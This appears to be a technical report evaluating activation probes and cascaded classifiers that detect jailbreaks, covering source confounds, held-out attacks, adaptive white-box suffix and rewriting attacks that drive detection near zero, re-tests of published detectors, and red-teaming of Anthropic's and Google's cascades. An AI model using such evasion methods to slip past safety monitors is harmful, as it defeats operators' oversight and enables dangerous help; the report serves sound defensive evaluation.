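Numerical variation appears to be a minor concern for a probe that screens prompts. When a probe monitors replies, a changed verdict may be correct, since one reply may be harmful and another harmless. But an operator who reruns a flagged conversation to investigate it may get a different reply and no flag. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, not harmful requests, and the batches contained at most 16 inputs. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive to numerical variation, because they must work at low false positive rates on harder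 examples, where more inputs lie close to the threshold.

### When a probe learns the source of a text

Ordinary test data may not reveal that a probe has learned the wrong cue. Suppose a developer takes harmful examples from a collection of jailbreaks and harmless ones from customer service chats. If the test examples come from the same two collections, a probe that has learned only to tell the collections apart will still score very well.

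To check for this, the developer can run the probe on two harmless collections and calculate the AUROC between them. A probe that responds only to harmfulness should score both collections similarly, so the AUROC should be near 0.5. An AUROC far from 0.5 in either direction means that something other than harmfulness is affecting the scores.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applied this control to two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. The table gives the AUROCs.

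| Comparison | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.792 | 0.866 |

The early-layer probe separates two harmless collections better than it separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe does detect harmfulness, but its score also depends on where a text comes from. The 0.792 figure is harder to interpret because the study does not name the two collections. If one of them contains more requests on sensitive subjects, even a good probe might give it somewhat higher scores.

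A probe with this weakness may need a different threshold for each source of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark and 15% of those in a separate test for needless refusals. Both sets contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they are harder than most real traffic. But a service that security researchers or doctors use heavily could receive many such requests, and its false positive rate would then be far higher than the rate measured on general instructions.

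A developer can also test the probe on each dataset in turn after training it on the others. *Latent Undertow* did this with 29 public datasets. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, the linear probe on the last token had an AUROC of 0.998 and an accuracy above 99%. On datasets left out of training, five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 and accuracies between 77% and 81%, before the researchers added any typing errors. On the seven test datasets that contained both malicious and harmless messages, the linear probe caught an average of 38.9% of the malicious messages at a false positive rate of 1%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset. Reading the activation after the added text raised this to 47.2%, still far below the 99.3% it caught when training and test examples came from the same datasets.

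Leaving datasets out of training shows how much the probe's performance drops on unfamiliar sources, and comparing harmless collections helps explain why. A large drop could also mean that the new dataset contains a kind of attack the probe has never seen.

### Attack types left out of training

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested probes on unfamiliar attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. When training and testing used the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five open models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

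The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than random guessing. But accuracy on omitted methods was consistently higher for a Mistral model with little safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt, so a probe trained on some of them may have learned nothing that applies to a new one.

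Another possible reason for the drop is that some methods worked much more often than others, so a probe could predict success partly by recognising the method, which would not help with a new one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because steering the models with the probes changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed is also a different task from detecting a harmful request. A jailbreak may change how the model responds while leaving the harmful subject easy to recognise. The Gemini probes detect the subject, and some worked well on jailbreak techniques that were not in their training data. The selected design missed 2.4% of these attacks, while the mean linear probe missed 70.5%. The selected design did much worse on conversations that became harmful over several turns, missing 26.3% of them. The training data contained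 only 41 such conversations.

A probe that fails one of these tests is unsuitable for any service that receives that kind of input. The mean linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in the long inputs, even though no one had designed those inputs around its weights, so an attacker would need no special knowledge to get past it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a probe is suitable, because an attacker can search for the remaining failures and reuse them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe flagged 89% of plain harmful prompts, but none of the 300 prompts that an automated search adapted to it.

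## Testing the probe against an adaptive attacker

A probe that does well on ordinary inputs and collected jailbreaks still needs to be tested against attacks adapted to evade it. In published tests on small open models, several detectors that caught most ordinary attacks caught almost none of the adapted ones. Two detectors that compare measurements across layers did much better, but the evidence for each comes from its own designers.

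### How to run the test

The developer first decides what the attacker can see and how long it may search. The usual worst case is white-box access to both the model and the probe. The search budget matters because a failed search proves only that the attacker found nothing within that budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack tried a median of 720 candidate prompts for each harmful request.

The attack must also account for the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the probe on every candidate prompt, as a live service would, and their search could return only a prompt that the probe let through. An attack described as adaptive may still be a weak test. The original paper on JBShield, a jailbreak detector, reported that an attack adapted to the detector never succeeded. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, then built another adapted attack, which succeeded on about half of their prompts.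 They point out that the original paper does not describe its attack in detail.

The threshold has to be fixed before the attack begins, at a false positive rate that the service could tolerate. The joint success rate then counts only the attempts that meet both of the attacker's conditions:

attempts that are both unflagged and harmful / all attempts

An attack's success rate can be misleading if it leaves out prompts for which the search produced nothing. Derya and Sunar report success rates of 53.4% for their final attack and 50% for a simpler version, but these rates exclude 12 of 100 such prompts for the final attack and 6 of 100 for the simpler one. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the 100 prompts, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the smaller denominator.

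*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates joint success by multiplying the share of attacks that jailbreak the model by the share that the detector misses. This is correct only if the two are independent. Suppose 72% of attacks jailbreak the model and the detector misses 24%. The product is 17%, but the true joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, depending on how many of the missed attacks also jailbreak the model. Counting the attacks that both jailbreak the model and evade the detector gives the joint rate without assuming independence.

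Judging whether an output is harmful introduces further errors. The model that graded replies for Alotaibi and Ahmed refused to judge 240 of 8,003, mostly replies to successful attacks. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points. When the model graded the same reply twice, its verdicts differed 4.7% of the time, so the researchers had it judge each reply five times and used the majority verdict. One of the researchers then labelled 618 replies, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the verdicts, and called 494 harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders.

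An automated attack can also exploit a flawed scoring rule. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve their attacks on Gemini, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success until the researchers changed the rule to count it as a failure.

The search is random, so the developer has to repeat it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on an unprotected Vicuna-7B and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, so many requests succeeded in one run and failed in another. With a single run, a developer could easily credit the probe with stopping an attack that failed by chance.

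### A probe that missed every adapted attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe for Vicuna-7B, which had an AUROC of 0.933, flagged 89 of 100 plain harmful requests. They then attacked each request in three independent runs, and the probe flagged none of the 300 adapted prompts. This is partly because the search could return only unflagged prompts. It matters more that the search found such a prompt for every request in every run.

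None of these prompts came close to the threshold of −5.2. The highest score was −10.5, and adaptation had lowered the average score by 66.4 points. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the probe already flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts and would have had to flag even more to catch the highest-scoring attack.

The adapted prompts also got Vicuna-7B to give harmful help, in 73% of the 300 attempts with the probe in place and 74% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. On plain requests, the model gave harmful help 7% of the time without the probe and 3% with it, so most of the 89 plain requests that the probe flagged would have failed without the probe.

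In a second kind of attack, a language model rewrites the request after seeing the target's reply. The probe again made little difference, with the attack succeeding in 21% of attempts with the probe and 22% without it. These rates are lower than for the first attack, possibly because the second tried a median of only 24 candidates per request. But the kind of attack can matter more than the number of candidates tried. A separate text classifier in the same study let through 3% of the first kind of attack and 19% of the second, even though the second tried one-thirtieth as many candidates. Testing with only one kind of attack can therefore make a safeguard look much stronger than it is.

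The probe blocked more of the attacks on Llama 2 7B. For 48 of 100 requests, the search found no unflagged prompt within its budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed do not count these as successes for the probe, because the same attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of the 48.

The same problem appeared in a larger set of 800 prompts, produced by attacks on various safeguards for Llama 2. The probe flagged 514 of them, or 64%, but this hardly changed which attacks succeeded. A developer who reported only the block rate would credit the probe with stopping attacks that mostly would have failed without it.

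The experiment on Llama 2 also shows why attacks on the protected and unprotected models need comparable searches. Measured attack success was 30% with the probe and 15% without it, although the probe can hardly have helped the attacker. The attacks on the protected model started from prompts found in the earlier search and then searched further, so they had a larger total search budget.

Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 date from 2023 and are much smaller than current commercial models. The tests covered only single prompts, not longer conversations. The exact rates may not hold for a modern service, but the results show that a probe can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still provide no measurable protection.

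### Re-tests of published detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested four published detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then adapted an automated suffix search to each detector. On Vicuna-7B, all four caught 0% of the adapted attacks. On Llama 2 7B, they caught between 0% and 28%.

One of the four detectors, HiddenDetect, compares the activation at the last token with a refusal direction at several layers. It caught 83% of ordinary suffix attacks on Llama 2 but only 4% of the adapted ones. Of the adapted attacks, 81% jailbroke the model. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by the 96% that evaded detection to estimate that 78% did both. Multiplying the rates causes little error here because HiddenDetect missed so many attacks that the true figure must be between 77% and 81%.

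JBShield computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, each from a single layer. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering only one score. In Derya and Sunar's final attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every prompt the search produced, but the score for harmful content fell below its threshold for nearly all of them.

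Recalibrating JBShield did not fix this. Derya and Sunar recalibrated it with 10 to 50 examples of each kind and repeated the attack each time. Between 44% and 64% of the resulting prompts succeeded.

The table compares these results with those for two newer detectors, RTV and MTK, and for Gemini. The "before" column refers to ordinary suffix attacks, except for the Vicuna-7B and Gemini probes, where it refers to harmful requests in their original wording. Where the researchers did not report a detection rate, the table gives the AUROC.

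| Detector | Attacker's access | Model | Detection before | Detection after | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe | Model and probe | Vicuna-7B | 89% | 0% | 73% |
| HiddenDetect | Model and detector | Llama 2 7B | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| HiddenDetect | Model and detector | Vicuna-7B | AUROC 0.954 | 0% | 90% |
| JBShield | Model and detector | Llama 3 8B | 98% | about 0% | 47% |
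| RTV | Model and detector | Llama 3 8B | 88% | not reported | 7% |
| MTK | Model and detector | Llama 2 7B | 95% | 76% | 17% |
| MTK | Model and detector | Vicuna-7B | AUROC 0.957 | 85% | 13% |
| Selected Gemini probe | Text, one rewrite per request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 58% | not reported |

The rows come from different attacks, budgets and false positive rates, so small differences between them mean little.

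Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tested probes that read the first few tokens of the model's reply. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and now says the experimental results are not supported, so those results cannot show whether reading the reply makes a probe harder to evade.

### Rewritten attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues provide evidence from a much more capable model and a more realistic attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative for each short cyberattack request in their test set, with the request worked naturally into the text. An automated grader checked that the target model's reply was still harmful, because rewriting can make a harmful request harmless.

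The table gives the share of attacks missed by the selected probe and by each language model prompted to classify requests.

| Classifier | Original wording | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of requests in their original wording. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, but it missed about twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini did. A developer who tested only known jailbreaks would have wrongly concluded that the probe was better against an attacker who rewrites requests.

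Other probe designs caught more of the rewritten attacks but usually raised more false alarms. One MultiMax version missed 3.94% of the attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. The linear probe with a moving average missed 14.15% but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. A close variant of the selected probe was more promising, missing 22.97% of the attacks and flagging 1.85% of long harmless inputs, although it flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe did.

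Each request was rewritten in a single step. A persistent attacker might do better, although Kramár and colleagues had first tried revising each prompt repeatedly after feedback and found this not significantly better than one rewrite. They had also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rewriting instructions, so the single step drew on an earlier search. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

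### What evasion costs the attacker

Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4's loss of ability under attacks on classifiers that read text. But an attacker may be able to lower a probe's score with a much smaller change.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that adapted attacks on Vicuna-7B produced harmful replies about as often with the probe as without it. Both sets of prompts were jailbreaks, so this comparison measures only the added effect of evading the probe. The jailbreak itself may have lowered the quality of the replies.

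The results for MTK suggest a stronger trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of their attack on Llama 2, each with nine levels of emphasis on evading the detector. In one version, detection fell from 80% at the lowest emphasis to 29% at the highest, but the share of attacks that jailbroke the model also fell, from 62% to 21%.

Nearly half of the prompts that the final attack produced against JBShield did not lead to harmful output. This may overstate how much evading JBShield reduces the attack's success, because the search stopped as soon as JBShield no longer flagged the prompt and the model no longer refused, without checking whether the reply was harmful. An attacker who kept searching might have turned some of these failures into successes.

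All of these studies report whether a reply was harmful, but not how much useful help it contained. A vague answer and a complete set of instructions can both count as a success. Anthropic's method of grading replies against those of an unprotected model would better measure how much useful help the attacker loses. This comparison matters most when the attacker needs long and exact instructions, because a few errors could make the answer useless.

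### Keeping the probe secret

Keeping the probe secret helps only if attackers do worse when they don't know about it. A developer can measure this by running the same kind of attack with and without knowledge of the probe and comparing the joint success rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took the prompts from one run of the attack on the unprotected Vicuna-7B model and tested them with the probe switched on. The success rate fell only from 76% to 75%, so an attacker who didn't know about the probe would still have got past it almost every time.

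Prompts adapted to a different safeguard, which compares the model's replies to several altered copies of a request, did less well. They succeeded 74% of the time without the probe and 59% with it. One defence can therefore detect some attacks designed to evade another, although this result also comes from a single run.

Keeping the detector secret would have helped JBShield much more. When Derya and Sunar used an attack that suppressed refusal but ignored the detector, it succeeded on at most 6 of 100 prompts, compared with 47 for the adapted attack. JBShield had an advantage in this test because its designers calibrate it on examples of the type of attack it is meant to catch. An attacker who didn't know about the detector might have done better with a type of attack missing from those examples.

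Even where secrecy helps at first, the benefit may not last, because each blocked request reveals something about the probe, so an operator could replace the probe from time to time. RTV's results give this some support, since it caught all 164 prompts adapted to JBShield at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% at 1%. But RTV works quite differently from JBShield, and retraining the same kind of probe on new data might change much less. Derya and Sunar repeated the attack after each recalibration, which cannot show whether the old prompts would still have worked.

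### Reading more layers

A detector that reads several layers makes the attacker control more of the model's activations, but whether this helps depends on how the detector combines the layers. HiddenDetect reads several layers and still caught almost none of the adapted attacks. Derya and Sunar cite Bailey and colleagues (2024), who got past activation-based defences that measured thousands of dimensions.

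RTV, the replacement that Derya and Sunar propose for JBShield, looks for inconsistency. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers of Llama 3 8B and at the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then measures how far this list is from the average μ of a reference group:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the 15 numbers within the group. The formula gives the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies and which numbers normally vary together.

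Suppose there are only two measurements, one from each of two layers, with a correlation of 0.9. A prompt one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. A prompt one standard deviation above average on the first and one below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither measurement is unusual alone.

RTV measures how far a prompt is from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plain harmful ones, and flags it if it is far from both. It therefore lets plain harmful requests through and relies on the model to refuse them. It is meant to catch prompts altered to stop the model from refusing.

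Derya and Sunar adapted two attacks to RTV. The better one jailbroke the model on about 95% of prompts but evaded the detector at the same time on only 7%. They attribute this to the attacker's aims conflicting, because suppressing refusal changes the same measurements that must stay normal to evade RTV. If they are right, a longer search would help the attacker only a little.

The adapted attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. But the researchers stopped every search at 600 steps, and most searches used most of those steps, so the experiment does not show how many would have succeeded with more time. RTV also caught only 58% of jailbreaks that another language model had rewritten in natural language, compared with 77% for JBShield, even though nobody had adapted these attacks to either detector.

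MTK, the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, compares a new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful. At each layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while a jailbreak may start near the harmful ones and move away in later layers. A second program, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks.

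Under the attacks in the table, MTK caught 76% of adapted prompts on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna-7B, far more than the four older detectors. But ranks do not change smoothly with the activations, so the usual mathematical tools for improving a suffix could not target them directly, and Zhang and colleagues used approximations. MTK may have done well partly because these approximations were weak. An attacker with a copy of MTK could avoid them by running it on each candidate prompt, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their probe.

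Mitra gives a theoretical reason to distrust a defence that checks only one layer, and this reason does not depend on the unsupported experiments. If the defence checks whether the activations at that layer resemble harmless ones, it cannot stop an attack that makes them do so. This is true almost by definition, and it also applies to several layers if an attacker can imitate harmless activations at all of them. The argument matters in practice only if some text can do this and still get harmful help from the model.

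Reading more layers can be worthwhile even if it only makes an attack take more work. If an attack takes thirteen times as much work, an attacker with a private copy only needs more computing time, but one attacking a closed service also gives the operator more chances to notice the search.

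## Combining probes with other safeguards

An attacker who adapts to a probe can often get past it, so a probe is a poor choice as a service's only safeguard. Developers can pair it with a slower classifier that reads the text of the exchange. Anthropic and Google have both built cascades, in which a probe screens everything and passes some cases to a language model. A cascade costs far less than running the language model on all traffic. Whether it also stops more attacks depends largely on how often the probe and the language model miss the same attacks.

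### Anthropic's cascade

The cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026 guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange while Claude is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to judge a reply together with its prompt. It then combines the two logits:

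final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the system flags every exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the reply continues. If the classifier's logit is only −1, the final score is 0.65, and the system stops the reply. The classifier can therefore overrule the probe, but only when it is fairly confident that the exchange is harmless.

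Anthropic tried the cascade on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole cascade flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

The probe's threshold can be this low because users don't notice when an exchange is escalated to the second classifier. It also needs to be low, because the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags.

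The 500 flags include any real attacks, so at most 500 are false alarms. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all production traffic. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first published classifiers. Most of that drop came before the probe was added. A later version of the first design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a cascade of two text classifiers refused 0.036%, slightly less than the cascade with the probe.

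The probe clearly reduced the compute required. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade used an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. A probe adds almost no compute as the first stage, and escalating 5.5% of exchanges takes 0.055 units. The ratio of 0.43 to 0.055 is 7.9, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the cascade with the probe would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4, whereas its first published classifiers added 23.7%.

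### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic offered rewards to people who could break the cascade. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No strategy got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

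Anthropic says no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability would count as universal under the common definition, which requires success on most questions in a domain.

The table compares the cascade with three earlier Anthropic systems. The 95% intervals assume that each count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events.

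| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) |

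The measured rate for the cascade with the probe is about a quarter of the rate for the oldest system, but the two intervals overlap between 1.0 and 2.8. Intervals can overlap even when the rates differ, so it helps to compare the counts directly. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the 14 vulnerabilities would tend to divide between them in proportion to the number of attempts, and the cascade would have one or none about 15% of the time. If the cascade with the probe and the cascade of two text classifiers had the same rate, a result at least this favourable to the probe would occur about half the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because one person's attempts build on one another and are not independent.

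The conditions also changed between the tests. For both cascades, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and marking schemes to practise on. These changes should have helped attackers. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting ones that answered six or seven. The guarded models also differed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that this matters much when comparing the two oldest systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

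The red-teaming is therefore good evidence that the cascade is hard to break by hand, but little evidence that adding the probe made it harder to break. It was also too small to rule out that the probe made the system somewhat weaker than the cascade of two text classifiers.

Finding no universal jailbreak in a reward programme is weak evidence that none exists. Participants also failed to find one that got answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

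Automated attacks have since become stronger. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated attack method at least as good as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic tested the method on eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. In all 24 combinations, the method matched or beat the best human submission, taking 24 to 48 hours where participants had taken weeks or months. The classifiers were in use between April and September 2026, so they may not have been the cascade that the January paper tested. Even so, hours of human effort are now a poor measure of how long a well-equipped attacker would need.

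### Gemini's cascade

Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini cascade two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to a language model, which then decides alone.

The simplest way to choose the thresholds is to place them at equal distances on either side of the probe's ordinary threshold. The researchers got better results by choosing each separately. An operator who minds false alarms more than missed attacks can then send more of the high scores than of the low ones for checking.

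With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had its lowest weighted error when it sent about 8% of inputs to Flash. This error was lower than that of the selected probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending more inputs to Flash increased the error, probably because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. For example, the probe was better on known jailbreaks, so replacing its confident classifications with Flash's would lose some correct ones.

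The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. The researchers also drew the curve of cost against error from the test data, which tends to make its lowest point look slightly better than it would on new data.

The cost saving is much larger than this uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Running Flash on 8% of inputs would normally cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of them, so the cascade they describe must either use Flash less often or pass it inputs that are shorter than average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level.

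Like Anthropic's cascade, this one cannot catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Flash was better than the probe at catching attacks rewritten as narratives, but this helps the cascade only when the probe's score for a rewritten attack falls between the thresholds.

### Which companies use probes

Google uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed these probes, but the live system may not use their cascade.

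A cascade can also start with a fast topic classifier instead of a probe, as in two OpenAI systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite. In one, the first classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines anything that does. A topic filter should be harder to fool by disguising harmful intent, but it also sends every harmless biology question to the second stage.

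It is less clear which safeguards Anthropic's newer models use. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has unusually strict filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* links them to a cheaper and more reliable detection system that Anthropic introduced earlier that year. The description fits the cascade that includes the probe, but it is not specific enough to confirm that they are the same system.

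Fable 5 also shows how far a company can lower the threshold for flagging queries when a flag has milder consequences. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model's safeguards flag about 5% of a user's ordinary queries. That rough figure would mean 50,000 flags per million queries, a hundred times the rate in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. A flagged query typically goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. The filters also cover cyberattacks and the development of advanced AI models, which the Sonnet 4.5 cascade did not.

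### When a second safeguard helps

Suppose two safeguards examine every attack and either can block it. An attack then succeeds only if both miss it. Let X₁ be 1 when the first safeguard misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the joint failure rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance equals the correlation r times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The joint failure rate is therefore

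p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each safeguard misses.

If p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, the product p₁p₂ is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. With r = 0, 2% of attacks get past both safeguards, so adding the second safeguard to the first cuts missed attacks by four fifths. With r = 0.62, the share that gets past both is 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.12, or about 9.4%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first safeguard alone would let through 100, and the pair would let through about 94.

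A correlation of 0.62 is close to the maximum here. The two safeguards cannot both miss more than the 10% that the first misses, so r cannot exceed 0.08/0.12, or about 0.67. At that value, the second safeguard catches nothing that the first misses and adds only false alarms and cost.

In a cascade, the second classifier examines only what the first one escalates. If a probe fails to escalate 2% of attacks and the second stage clears 10% of the rest, the cascade misses about 12% of attacks (1 − 0.98 × 0.9). Screening with the probe saves money, but it lets through some attacks that the second stage would have caught.

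Differences between the classifiers can still help Anthropic's cascade, through the weighted score in its second stage. Treat each logit as the correct value plus a random error, and suppose that the errors of the probe and the classifier vary equally and have correlation r. The variance of the combined error, as a multiple of the variance of either one, is

0.55² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × r = 0.505 + 0.495r

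If the classifiers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the standard deviation of the combined error is 71% of a single classifier's, which makes harmful and harmless exchanges easier to separate. At r = 0.62 it is 90%, and at r = 1 there is no improvement.

### Do probes and text classifiers fail on different attacks?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found some evidence that probes and text classifiers complement each other. On their recorded jailbreaks, a weighted average of the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Averaging two text classifiers gave only a modest improvement, even though it takes more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for evaluation, which makes every combination look a little better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the classifier, because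 equal weights did almost as well.

To explain the difference, the researchers compared how the classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts from least to most suspicious. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in their rankings than the two text classifiers did. This is to be expected, because both text classifiers are fine-tuned language models that process the same text, while the probe uses the activations of the model under attack.

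Anthropic also argues that attackers will find Claude's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. The experiment used recorded attacks, so it did not test that claim. Alotaibi and Ahmed's adapted attacks on Vicuna-7B are evidence against it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to measure whether different safeguards fail on different attacks. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, including two probes, a separate text classifier with 8 billion parameters and a filter for text to which the model assigns low probability. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and compared which requests got past each one.

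Two safeguards can fail on the same requests just because those requests are easy. As a baseline, the researchers used the correlation between repeated runs of the attack on the unprotected model, which was 0.62. Of the 21 possible pairs of safeguards, 15 did not include the text classifier. Their correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none differed from the baseline by more than the measurement error. After the researchers accounted for how easily each request succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation for these pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

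The six pairs that included the text classifier had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. These are weak evidence of diversity because they mostly result from differences in attack success rates. The attack succeeded 3% of the time against the text classifier and 73% against the middle-layer probe. With rates so far apart, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.11, even if every attack that gets past the text classifier also gets past the probe.

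In a further test, the researchers gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, collected from all their searches. The text classifier blocked 786, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the early-layer probe and the improbable-text filter blocked none. The failures of those last two had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything.

The study therefore could not show that any pair of safeguards was diverse. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, which was only that a probe and a text classifier agree less than two text classifiers do when scoring recorded attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead measured successes by an attacker who adapted to each safeguard. Two classifiers can make different mistakes on recorded attacks because they rely on different cues, but an attacker who searches for text that removes both sets of cues can make both fail.

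The probes also differ greatly in strength. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a large model and was trained on a large collection of exchanges about weapons. The Vicuna probe stopped almost none of the adapted attacks, so it could add almost nothing to another safeguard. The study's measurements are also imprecise. A typical 95% interval for one pair is about 0.34 wide, so moderate diversity could have gone undetected.

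To test whether Anthropic's probe adds protection against adaptive attackers, researchers would need to compare results with and without the probe's score in the final decision, keeping the attackers, questions and guarded model the same. The published red-teaming changed all three between systems.

### Testing the whole system

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked several combinations of safeguards directly to check whether a combination's strength can be calculated from tests of each safeguard alone. They predicted that an attack would get through a combination only for requests that had got through each of its safeguards separately. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, where the attack succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard.

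| Combination | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the text classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
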